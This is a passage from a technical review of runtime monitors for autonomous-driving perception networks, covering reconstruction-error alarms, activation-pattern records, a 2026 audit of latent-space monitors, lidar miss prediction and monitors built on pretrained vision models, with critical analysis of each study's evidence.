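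The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose δ = 6 and τ = 25. The scores below are invented for a drive in which the car passes an unfamiliar road sign in frame 2 and heavy rain begins in frame 5.

| Frame t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M(t) | −2 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| S(t) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 19 | 27 |

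The sign raises S to 8, but the next two ordinary scores bring it back to 0. The rain keeps adding more than 6 per frame and triggers the alarm at frame 9. Without the floor at zero, a long stretch of ordinary frames would drive S far below zero, and the rain would first have to bring it back up.

If the scores settle at a level m above δ, the alarm takes roughly τ / (m − δ) frames. In one of the paper's settings, δ is 6 and τ is 156. A haze that held the scores at 5 would then never cause an alarm, while an unfamiliar but harmless district that held them at 7 would cause one about every eight seconds at the simulator's 20 frames a second. Accumulating the scores therefore handles brief oddities well but doesn't help when a long, mild change keeps them on the wrong side of δ.

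With this setting, the monitor detected all 92 episodes in which the rain exceeded level 20 and raised no false alarms in the other 108. The average delay was 18.65 frames (0.93 seconds), during which a car at the starting speed travels about 25 metres. Other settings gave at most two false alarms, with average delays of 12 to 21 frames.

These results are excellent, but they rest on less evidence than 200 episodes might suggest. The example episode of ordinary braking lasted seven seconds. If that is typical, the 108 ordinary episodes total about 13 minutes of driving. With no false alarms in that time, the true rate could still be up to 14 an hour, at 95% confidence. The researchers also tuned the settings to keep the delay short, apparently on the same episodes. In one episode without intervention, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car hit the one ahead. But the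 researchers stopped each test simulation at the first alarm, so the results don't show how many collisions a warning would have prevented.

Computing time was a limit too. Processing ten versions of a frame took 37 of the 50 milliseconds available at that frame rate, and processing twenty took 75. Cai and Koutsoukos also tried a network that maps ordinary images close to a single point and uses the distance from that point as the score. On this task, it detected the rain without reconstructing the image, after 13 frames on average and with no false alarms, using a window of 20 frames. It took only 2.2 milliseconds.

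In a second test, black lines painted on a simulated road were meant to mislead a self-driving network. The monitor detected the lines in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, the monitor correctly flagged the image as unfamiliar, but the alarm was a false warning of danger. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open how to distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones using the images alone.

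### Plain images and small objects

Reconstruction also fails when an autoencoder rebuilds an unfamiliar image well. In *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Chen, Yoon and Shao trained an autoencoder on images of real driving in Mountain View, California, and tested it on images from a model car on an indoor track. The indoor images had a lower reconstruction error than the training images. The researchers attribute this to the plainness of the indoor images, much as density models favour simple images. An autoencoder learns to reproduce general features such as smooth surfaces and straight edges, which may be enough to rebuild a plain image.

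Chen and colleagues also made road images gradually brighter, as strong sun might. The steering error grew, but the reconstruction errors did not reveal the change, which is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to detect glare. The researchers suggest that squared error may not be very sensitive to brightness.

Small objects have little effect on the total, as with density models. Suppose that the distant pedestrian from the earlier example, 300 pixels in a 640 by 480 frame, is missing from the rebuilt image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each of those pixels is wrong by 0.5, the average squared error rises by

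(300 / 307,200) × 0.5² ≈ 0.00024

The gamma distribution that Stocco and Calzana fitted to errors on normal frames has a standard deviation of about 0.01. If errors on this frame varied by a similar amount, the missing pedestrian would change the score by a fortieth of a standard deviation. No threshold on the total could detect that reliably. Accumulation would not help much either, since the extra error would still be tiny compared with δ.

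To give more weight to the parts of the image that matter for driving, Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposes multiplying the reconstruction error at each pixel by a saliency map, an estimate of how much that pixel contributed to the driving network's output. This gives the monitor some of the connection to the driving network that a separate autoencoder lacks. It should reduce false alarms from objects such as roadside signs, which autoencoders often reconstruct badly and which may not affect the steering. But if the driving network has missed a pedestrian, the saliency there will be low, so the monitor will miss the pedestrian too.

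Chen and colleagues replaced image reconstruction with a second network trained to predict the size of the steering error. Its inputs are the saliency map and ten features from near the end of the driving network. As brightness increased, the predicted error rose along with the actual steering error. The network also detected tiny deliberate changes to the image that the autoencoders missed, but its training had included changes of the same kind, so the brightness result is better evidence that it can handle something new.

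Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues, in *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*, abandoned reconstruction for a different reason. They found autoencoders adequate on small datasets, but argue that on large collections of high-resolution driving images, the difference in reconstruction error between familiar and unfamiliar scenes disappears. Their network learns to tell each training image from all the others, and the monitor measures how far a new image's features lie from those of the training set. On everyday photographs in 20 groups, this method beat autoencoders by 7%. The monitor doesn't have to reconstruct every detail of the image, but it can miss whatever the feature extractor has discarded.

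## Comparing a network's activity with a record from training

A monitor can use the features that the driving network already computes for every frame. After training, engineers run the training images through the network once more and record how one of its layers responds. In operation, the monitor checks whether a new image produces similar activity. This adds little computation, and unlike the score of a separate autoencoder, the record describes the network that makes the decisions. However, feature collapse limits every monitor of this kind, because the network can give an unfamiliar image nearly the same features as a training image.

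Researchers proposed three fairly simple kinds of record in 2018 and 2019, and later monitors have built on all of them.

### On-off patterns

Many networks replace a neuron's value with zero whenever it is negative. Each neuron is then either off (zero) or on (positive), so a layer of 40 neurons produces a string of 40 zeros and ones. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) stored a set of these strings for each class, using only training images that the network had classified correctly. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor checks whether the image's string is in the set for the predicted class. If the network labels a scooter as a car and no correctly classified training image of a car produced the same string, the monitor raises an alarm.

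The monitor accepts any pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ places. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, since 40 neurons have about a trillion possible patterns and the training set has only tens of thousands of images. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the only recorded pattern is 001. With γ = 1, the monitor accepts 001, 101, 011 and 000, and rejects the other four. With γ = 2, it rejects only 110.

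The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, of which the network misclassified 1.19%. The table converts their percentages into counts per 10,000 images.

| γ | Images flagged | Mistakes among them | Share of all 119 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

With γ = 2, the monitor misses 84% of the network's mistakes. The paper emphasises that the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4% of images and that nearly a third of its alarms are correct, which are both good results.

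They also built a monitor for stop signs. With γ = 3, it flagged 4.58% of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. These percentages are consistent with 6 mistakes among 11 flagged images. If those were the counts, the true share of mistakes among flagged images could be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths.

The stop-sign monitor used only the 21 of the layer's 84 neurons that most influenced the answer. The researchers stored the patterns in a decision diagram, a compact structure that becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. This limit matters less now because a newer version, described in a 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, keeps the patterns as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor.

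### Boxes

An on-off pattern treats a value of 0.1 the same as a value of 50. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) recorded ranges instead. For each class, their monitor stores the smallest and largest value that each neuron took on the training images. Together these ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron.

In the paper's example, a layer has two neurons, and four training images of one class produce the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If the network assigns a new image to this class, the monitor accepts the values (0.45, 0.50) but rejects (0.45, 0.30), because 0.30 is below the second neuron's range.

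The monitor never rejects an image that the researchers used to build the box, but it can miss an unknown object whose values also fall inside. Misses are especially likely when the training values form separate groups. If half of them lie near (1, 1) and half near (5, 5), a single box also contains (1, 5), which is unlike anything in training. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group the values first and draw a box around each group.

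They tested the monitor by training networks on some classes of a dataset and treating the remaining classes as unknown. Using boxes in four layers, the monitor checked 10,000 digits in about 2 seconds. Checking on-off patterns instead took 17 seconds with one layer, and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. A more complicated shape with diagonal sides took 121 seconds, and it detected fewer unknown digits and raised more false alarms than the boxes in four layers.

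However, boxes need a lot of data. The traffic-sign dataset had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to cover the ranges, so the researchers used coarser groups and made every box 10% larger. Objects that are rare on the road would also have too few training images.

Engineers can also use boxes to help prove safety properties of a network. Proving that a large network behaves safely on every possible image is usually impractical, but it is much easier to analyse only the layers after the box, for every point inside it. Suppose engineers prove that no point in the box can produce a steering command beyond some limit. As Cheng and colleagues explain in their tutorial, the proof then holds in operation for as long as the values stay inside the box, which the monitor checks. This only works for outputs that engineers can identify as unsafe in advance, so it cannot show that an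 ordinary steering command is right for the road ahead.

### A guarantee against needless alarms

Monitors of both kinds caused trouble on a laboratory race track. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, reports that tiny changes, such as in the daylight, could push neurons slightly outside the record and cause false alarms when nothing was wrong. Cheng's remedy was to record, for each training image x and each neuron j, every value the neuron could take if the image changed slightly:

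[ min Φⱼ(x + δ), max Φⱼ(x + δ) ], for all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ Δ

Here Δ is the largest change allowed in any one pixel. For example, a neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ outputs 0.7 for the training input (0.5, 0.3). With Δ = 0.1, its lowest possible output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. An ordinary record would contain only 0.7 for this image, while the robust record contains every value from 0.4 to 1.0. For on-off patterns, the robust record accepts both states of a neuron whose range includes both positive and negative values.

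This guarantees that the monitor raises no alarm for a new image that is within Δ of some training image in every pixel. On the track, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At 30 frames a second, false alarms would fall from about 670 an hour to 135, which is still far too many for a car that has to act on each one.

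A wider record also accepts more inputs that it should reject. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms rarely gave any warning. This may be partly because the software calculates cautious bounds, treating each neuron's range as independent of the others. For example, if two neurons both equal x₁ and a later neuron subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But if x₁ can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the software calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This excess can grow from layer to layer.

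The guarantee can even ensure that the monitor accepts an image it should reject. Suppose the training data include an image of an empty road in fog, and a pedestrian on that road is so faint that no pixel changes by more than Δ. The monitor is then certain to accept the image with the pedestrian.

### Distance to class averages

Boxes still treat the neurons within a group separately, so they can accept an odd combination of ordinary values. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how neurons vary together. With features z = Φ(x), the score is

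D(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average of the features for class c in training. The matrix Σ, which all classes share, records how much each neuron varies around its class average and how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. A large D means that the image is far from every class.

Suppose there is one class and two neurons, whose average activity is (5, 5). Each neuron has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (6, 6) and (6, 4) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, and a box from 3 to 7 in each direction accepts both. But D is about 1 for (6, 6) and 20 for (6, 4), because at (6, 4) one neuron is above its average while the other is below, which is unusual for this class.

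The formula suits features that follow a bell curve in each class. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by showing that a model built on such curves gives class probabilities of the same form as an ordinary classifier's. That makes the assumption plausible, but features with other distributions could lead to the same kind of classifier. Engineers who assume a bell curve can set limits three standard deviations from the average and expect 99.7% of values to fall within them. Cheng and colleagues instead recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only 1 − 1/3², or 89%, within the same limits. To guarantee 99.7%, the limits would have to be about 18 standard deviations from the average, which is probably too wide to be useful.

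The original experiments used a network trained on CIFAR-10 to distinguish new CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers. The highest class probability at the output gave an AUROC of 0.899, and the plain Mahalanobis distance gave 0.939. Two additions raised the distance's AUROC to 0.991. One shifts the image slightly towards the nearest class before measuring the distance, and the other combines distances from several layers. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the additions increased the share of house numbers detected from 54.5% to 96.4%.

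These were the best results in the comparison, but the additions mattered more than the distance itself. An earlier method that used only the network's output, with a similar nudge, scored 0.967, better than the plain distance. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports that deliberately crafted inputs can also defeat monitors based on such distances.

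### From novelty to mistakes

Images of house numbers test whether a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, but a safety monitor needs to catch wrong answers. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) therefore ignored unfamiliar images that the network still classified correctly and measured how many of the network's mistakes the monitors caught. They set the threshold so that each monitor flagged 10% of the ordinary images that the network classified correctly. A monitor that flagged images at random at that rate would catch about 10% of the mistakes.

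| Record | Mistakes on ordinary photographs | Mistakes on blurred photographs | Mistakes on ordinary traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical range of each neuron | 10.8% | 5.0% | 41.1% |
| Typical ranges within three groups | 21.7% | 17.0% | 49.9% |
| Neurons taken together, as in the Mahalanobis distance | 24.2% | 12.5% | Not given |

The results are useful on traffic signs but poor on photographs. With blurred photographs, the simplest record did worse than random flagging. Blur seems to have made the network's activity look more ordinary, much as averaging pixels made images more likely under a density model. The method may therefore also do poorly at detecting fog or a dirty lens.

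Grouping the values improved the simple ranges but worsened the record that takes neurons together. With three groups, that record's catch rate on ordinary photographs fell from 24.2% to 16.2%. Monitoring more of the network's activity also does not necessarily help much, since dropping three-quarters of the neurons from the grouped ranges lowered the catch rate only from 21.7% to 19.6%.

### The September 2026 audit

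Engineers could instead train a monitor directly on the network's failures. A supervised probe is a small network that takes the main network's features as input and learns from labelled examples to predict when the main network will be wrong. Probes often predict failure well, which suggests that the features are useful for monitoring. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests whether the features still help when a monitor already has the network's outputs.

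They began with LaneSegNet, a network that uses seven cameras to map the lanes around a car. To measure its error, they matched predicted lanes with true ones. For each point on one lane in each pair, they measured the distance to the nearest point on the other, then did the same in reverse and averaged the results. A frame counted as a failure if the average error over its matched lanes was more than 0.5 metres. The table gives the results for 4,439 validation frames.

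| Information used | Type of monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Camera features, averaged over each whole image | Novelty | 0.636 |
| Features arranged as a view from above | Novelty | 0.729 |
| Both camera and view-from-above features | Supervised probe | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes only | Supervised | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes and features | Supervised | 0.811 |

The novelty monitors compressed the features to 128 numbers and fitted a mixture of bell curves to them, which makes them similar to the Mahalanobis record. They had some success, but the probe did clearly better. The best monitor used 167 numbers describing the lanes that LaneSegNet had drawn, and none of the features. These numbers included the lanes' length, curvature, smoothness and confidence, whether their width was consistent, and how close they were to duplicating one another. Many of these are named quantities, much like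 those that Aly's lane program checked.

Adding the features to this monitor changed the AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to +0.008. When the researchers repeated the comparison with five training runs, the average change was +0.006, and the interval again included zero. Combining the two monitors' final scores raised the AUROC by 0.007, but this made little practical difference. Among the frames left after rejecting the riskiest 20%, the failure rate was 32.78% with the combination and 32.86% without it.

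### Predicting failure and adding information

A feature can predict failure without adding any information. Suppose a planner fails on half of all bends but only a tenth of straight stretches, and one of its features is positive on bends. A probe that reads this feature will predict failure quite well. But the planned path also curves on bends, so a monitor that has the path already knows about the bend:

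P(failure | path, feature) = P(failure | path)

Comparing the probe with chance or with a weak alternative would not reveal this. The right test is to give the feature to a monitor that already has the outputs and measure how much the monitor improves. This test is the audit's most useful contribution, and it applies to any monitor that reads a network's internal activity.

The researchers ran the same test on VAD, a network that plans a car's path as six points over the next three seconds. The probe received 512 planning features, while the output monitor received only 24 numbers describing the car's current motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path.

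| Definition of failure | Planning features | Motion, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human driver's path above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same, or a collision that the human driver avoided | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Sideways error above 1 m after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading wrong by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
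| Path passes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not listed |
| Path touches the road boundary where the human driver's did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The small gain from adding features in the heading test could have been due to chance. Novelty predicted this network's failures little or no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526 when the researchers counted both large errors and collisions as failures.

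The choice of baseline made a big difference. For the same definition of failure, a baseline using the car's motion and command gave an AUROC of 0.753, and one using the path and command gave 0.815. The probe scored higher than both, at 0.844. If the researchers had tested only those two baselines, they would have concluded that internal access was worthwhile. But a baseline using motion, path and command together reached 0.900, higher than the probe.

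The test could be circular, because the first four definitions of failure compare the planned path with the human driver's, and the output monitor receives the planned path. The monitor may have learned what kinds of path tend to differ from a human's. To check this, the researchers added the last two definitions, which depend on the positions of other road users and the road boundary, neither of which the output monitor receives.

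It still did better than the probe on boundary contact, and adding the features did not help. This is good evidence against the objection. The evidence on clearance from other road users is weaker, because the results list no monitor with both kinds of information, and the AUROC with either kind alone is mediocre, at about 0.70. A monitor that predicts near-collisions this poorly would not be much use in a car.

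Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look, because the monitors had mostly learned to recognise turns. Heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the driving command alone predicted them with an AUROC of 0.795. Among sharply curved paths, every monitor was close to chance.

### What the audit leaves untested

The audit covered two networks and ordinary validation data. It did not test on-off patterns, boxes or the standard Mahalanobis score, and it did not deliberately introduce fog, a damaged lens or a new kind of sensor. Advani and colleagues say tests on other distribution shifts are needed. This gap is important because engineers designed these records mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs. An output monitor trained on failures in ordinary driving might be much less accurate in conditions where the network fails in new ways.

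Their definitions of failure also leave out some serious errors. The LaneSegNet test measured only lanes that it could match with true ones, so it ignored missing and invented lanes, and excluded frames without any match. The VAD tests used recorded drives, so the car never followed the planned path. A plan can differ from the human driver's and still be safe. After three seconds, 79% of plans put the car more than 1 metre ahead of or behind the human driver's position, perhaps often because of a harmless difference in speed.

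The audit also doesn't prove that the features contain no extra information. A network computes its output y from its features z, so the complete features must contain at least as much information about the input as the output does. The fall from 0.825 to 0.811 therefore probably reflects the difficulty of learning from many inputs with limited data. The researchers also averaged the features over large areas, which could easily have erased traces of a small object. A larger monitor that used the full features might do better, but it would need more data and computation.

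Still, the audit suggests that for ordinary errors, internal monitoring may have little or no advantage over a strong output monitor, contrary to a common assumption. A survey by Schotschneider and colleagues gives internal monitoring the highest rating for all three problems it considers: ordinary errors, unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks. But the ratings are based on a review of published methods, so they do not show what internal access adds to a strong output monitor. Output monitors are also easier to use when a carmaker buys a network from a supplier and cannot inspect its layers.

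### Missed objects in lidar data

Access to a network's internal activity should be most useful when the network misses an object completely. A badly drawn lane may look wrong in the output, but a missed pedestrian doesn't appear there. The early layers may still contain a trace of the pedestrian that the later layers failed to turn into a detection.

In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) tested this with two lidar detectors. They labelled a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one object, then trained a monitor on the detector's activity at different depths.

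| Source of activity | PointPillars detector, KITTI data | CenterPoint detector, NuScenes data |
|---|---|---|
| Processed lidar points, before the main layers | 0.842 | 0.920 |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 |
| All three combined | 0.831 | 0.929 |

The earlier stages gave better results on both datasets. This fits the metamer experiments and suggests that a layer near the output, which is the usual choice and the one both the on-off and box monitors use, may be a poor choice for detecting missed objects. However, reading the processed lidar points took 11.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 2 for the middle layer.

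On the NuScenes data, the middle-layer monitor caught 91% of the frames with a missed object and raised false alarms on 21% of the others. Using raw activity can also cause a monitor to make errors. Yatbaz, in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, reports that processing a camera-based detector's activity before passing it to the monitor reduced missed errors by 14% on one driving dataset.

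A more recent test gave weaker results. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) looked only for missed road users in the area that matters most, a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. Their monitor summarises the activity of each channel in a layer by its average, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The AUROC was 0.686 with a single frame and 0.704 with four frames covering 1.5 seconds. The earlier layers were again more useful than the late one. Combining the frames takes only 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

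The monitor was almost as good at predicting errors 0.5 or 1.5 seconds ahead, although some of these may have been misses that had already begun. But to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also had to flag 76% of the frames without one. About 15% of all frames contained a miss, so only about 18% of the alarms would be correct, hardly better than the 15% from flagging every frame. Catching only half of the frames with a miss still meant false alarms on 24% of the rest. The researchers therefore present the monitor as one source of evidence among several and do not recommend relying on it alone.

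The gap between 0.933 and 0.704 is large even though both tests used the same detector and dataset. The earlier study covered objects all around the car and counted an object as detected only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped closely. The later one counted an object as detected if a prediction of the right kind was within 3 metres, and its monitor used a much cruder summary of the network's activity. An AUROC for missed objects is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study defined a miss.

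Neither study shows whether internal access adds anything. The 2024 study has no strong monitor that uses only the detector's outputs. The 2026 study has an output-only monitor based on the highest confidence score in each frame, but its AUROC was 0.436, worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them is likely to have a high score. If so, counting the detected objects might predict misses better than the confidence score did. The outputs also show when the detector has followed a car for two seconds and then lost it. A stronger test would give one monitor the number, positions, confidence and recent movement of all the detected objects, then measure how much adding the early-layer activity improves it.

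## Checking driving images with a separate pretrained vision model

A driving network learns features that help it drive, so a monitor that reads those features misses whatever they leave out. One way around this is for the monitor to use features from a second network, trained separately on a much wider range of images. Lane keeping doesn't require features that respond to a mattress, but a model trained on hundreds of millions of web photographs probably has them. This kind of monitor also doesn't need access to the driving network.

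Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested this idea with 19 versions of four pretrained models:

- CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions.
- DINO learned from the ImageNet photographs without using their labels.
- DINOv2 extends DINO's method to a much larger collection of images.
- Grounding DINO learned to find the objects that a piece of text describes.

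### From image to verdict

The reference distribution came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German cities. The pretrained model, whose weights stay fixed, turns each training image into a list of several hundred numbers or more. The researchers then tried five ways of recording what these lists have in common. In the simplest, a new image with features f gets the average cosine of the angle between f and the features of each training image:

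c(x) = (1/n) Σ cos(f, fᵢ)

Scoring an image by its average cosine similarity to the training images can go wrong when the training images form separate groups. Suppose half of them have the features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). A training image scores 0.5, because its cosine similarity is 1 with its own group and 0 with the other. An image with the features (1, 1) belongs to neither group but scores 0.71, so it looks more familiar than the training images.

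A second method speeds this up by comparing f with the average of the training features. The third, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around most of the training features, and the fourth, a Gaussian mixture, fits several bell curves to them. The fifth is a normalising flow, a reversible network like Glow that estimates the density of features instead of pixels.

Engineers need a few familiar and unfamiliar images to set the threshold, so the method still relies on some assumptions about what will go wrong.

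### Obstacles, weather and lens flare

The table shows how many unfamiliar images the monitor accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. It includes one version of each of three models, all with a normalising flow. For the real weather, the reference images were clear-weather photographs from ACDC, a dataset that pairs each bad-weather image with a clear one of the same place.

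| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 37% | 46% |
| Objects inserted by computer | 2% | 43% | 69% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Heavier artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% | 80% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 31% |
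| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 28% |
| Indian roads | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Grounding DINO performed very well overall, with AUROCs of 0.95 on real obstacles and 0.99 on inserted objects. But it accepted more than a third of the images with light fog, so a car entering a fog bank might get its alarm late. The real rain images mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped, which may explain why they were hard to detect. The tests did not include a damaged sensor or a wrong exposure setting, and the closest conditions to a sensor fault were flare and raindrops.

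The obstacle results are harder to interpret than the weather results. The score describes the whole image, and the photographs of real obstacles come from different drives than the reference images, so the monitor may have responded partly to the street. The images with inserted objects avoid this problem, but a generative model added the objects, and the pretrained model may have detected traces of the editing.

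The best figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose them from 19 models and five scoring methods after seeing the test results, while an engineer has to choose one combination before knowing what the weather will be. One of these figures is for real rain, where CLIP with a one-class support vector machine accepted only 14% of the images.

### How much the pretraining helps

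Keser and colleagues compared their monitors with seven existing methods, all applied to a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They also tried the same flow on features from networks trained only on ImageNet. Some of the AUROCs are below.

| Monitor | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Heavier fog | Raindrops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street-scene network, nearest training features | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
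| Street-scene network, size of gradients | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, flow | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, flow | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet Swin-B, flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-B, flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pretraining on broader data clearly helped with objects. It mattered less for weather, where the gradient method did almost as well as Grounding DINO and better than the small CLIP model. When both used a ResNet-50, ImageNet features beat CLIP's on fog and raindrops. None of the baselines fitted a flow to the street-scene network's own features, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain over that network came from the new features and how much from the better density model.

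DINOv2 was weak in almost every test, although it is newer than DINO and learned from far more images. Its features may vary little with the weather, which helps it recognize objects but makes it less useful for monitoring. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found DINOv2 effective, and much better than CLIP at separating finely divided categories. Evidently, a model that detects new kinds of objects well can still be poor at detecting fog. The same paper reports that simply fine-tuning such models on the familiar data made detection worse, so adapting one to driving could remove the breadth that made it attractive.

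A pretrained model's training data can also overlap with the test data. DINOv2's training collection included Cityscapes and ACDC. Keser and colleagues note that their best results came from other models. That is a fair answer for Grounding DINO, because its listed training sets contain none of the test data. CLIP's training images are not public. Keser and colleagues argue that web photographs differ greatly from pictures taken by a calibrated car camera, but some overlap is still possible.

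### Familiar to the monitor, hard for the network

The Indian roads were the easiest case in the table, since no image passed the threshold. In operation, the monitor would have rejected every frame, even though the street-scene network still got part of each scene right. Rejecting them all may be the safe response in a country the network never trained on, but it doesn't help decide which frames the network can handle.

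To find out whether the scores carry that information, Keser and colleagues ignored the threshold and kept only the Indian images that looked most familiar. The overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, was 43.6% on all the images, 44.7% on the most familiar three-quarters, 46.9% on the top half and 49.4% on the top quarter. The score is related to the network's errors, but discarding three-quarters of the images raised the overlap by less than six percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that they also assumed something else would handle the discarded images perfectly.

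Running the second model also takes time. On a data-centre graphics processor, the larger version of Grounding DINO extracted features from 16 full-resolution images a second, about half the frames from a camera that records 30 a second. The smallest CLIP models processed about 63 a second. The researchers suggest checking fewer frames, which would be acceptable for fog, or shrinking the images, which would erase some of the detail of a distant pedestrian.

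### Predicting missed people

A network can also fail on images that are not unusual at all. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor on failures. They labelled a photograph unsafe if YOLOv8, a common object detector, missed at least one person in it. Their monitor turns the detector's features into 64 numbers, a, and DINO's features into another 64, b. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

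s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Training makes a and b point the same way when the detector found everyone, and apart when it missed someone. The monitor accepts an image if s is above 0.843. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a cosine near 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.125, so random features would almost certainly cause an alarm. The paper argues that the monitor will therefore raise an alarm when either model receives an unfamiliar input. This is a sensible default, but a trained network does not necessarily produce random features for such an input, as feature collapse shows. Also, a and b are not independent, because the part that produces a also takes DINO's features as input.

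The test used 2,693 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, containing 10,777 people. The detector found 64.3% of these people. When the monitor used a threshold meant to reject 5% of safe images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. The monitor's AUROC for detecting unsafe images was 0.929. Three novelty scores computed from the detector's own features reached only 0.525 to 0.543, which is strong evidence that unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of missed people in ordinary photographs.

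The gain is less impressive than it looks because people in rejected images are not counted. Crowded images are also much more likely to be unsafe. If the detector found each person independently with a probability of 0.643, it would find everyone in 17% of images with four people and in about 1% of images with ten. The monitor may have learned mainly to recognise crowds, and simply counting the detected people might identify some of the same unsafe images.

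The paper does not test such a count, or a monitor trained on the same labels with only the detector's features, so it is hard to know what DINO adds. The driving audit exposed the same gap in studies of internal activity. The paper does report that DINO's features alone gave 69.1% and that an ordinary classifier with both sets of features gave 83.7%, so the angle contributed less than one point. Replacing DINO with CLIP or another pretrained model made almost no difference.

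The detector's figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4% on photographs of people in rain, snow and fog. Its average over six unfamiliar sets, which also included cartoons, sketches and tattoos, rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but the paper's results contradict this.

### Checks phrased in words

Engineers cannot tell from any of these scores what the problem is. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text, could in principle report dense fog or a blocked lens. That would give engineers back the named quantities they lost when networks began to learn their own features.

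Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, asked four pretrained vision models to identify 232 road, weather and other conditions, with ten images of each. Given a plain list of the conditions, GPT-4o identified 40%. Splitting the task among five specialised prompts with step-by-step instructions raised the share to 73%, but used over 24,000 tokens of text per image. Asking the model to check its earlier answers lowered the share to 36%. The four models identified between 32% and 77% of the weather conditions.

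Each image had only one correct label, so this test measured missed conditions but not false alarms. The researchers conclude that 73% is too low for a monitor that works alone in a car, and suggest using the models to audit routes in advance. All four models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones would probably do better, but they would still have to run fast enough in a car.

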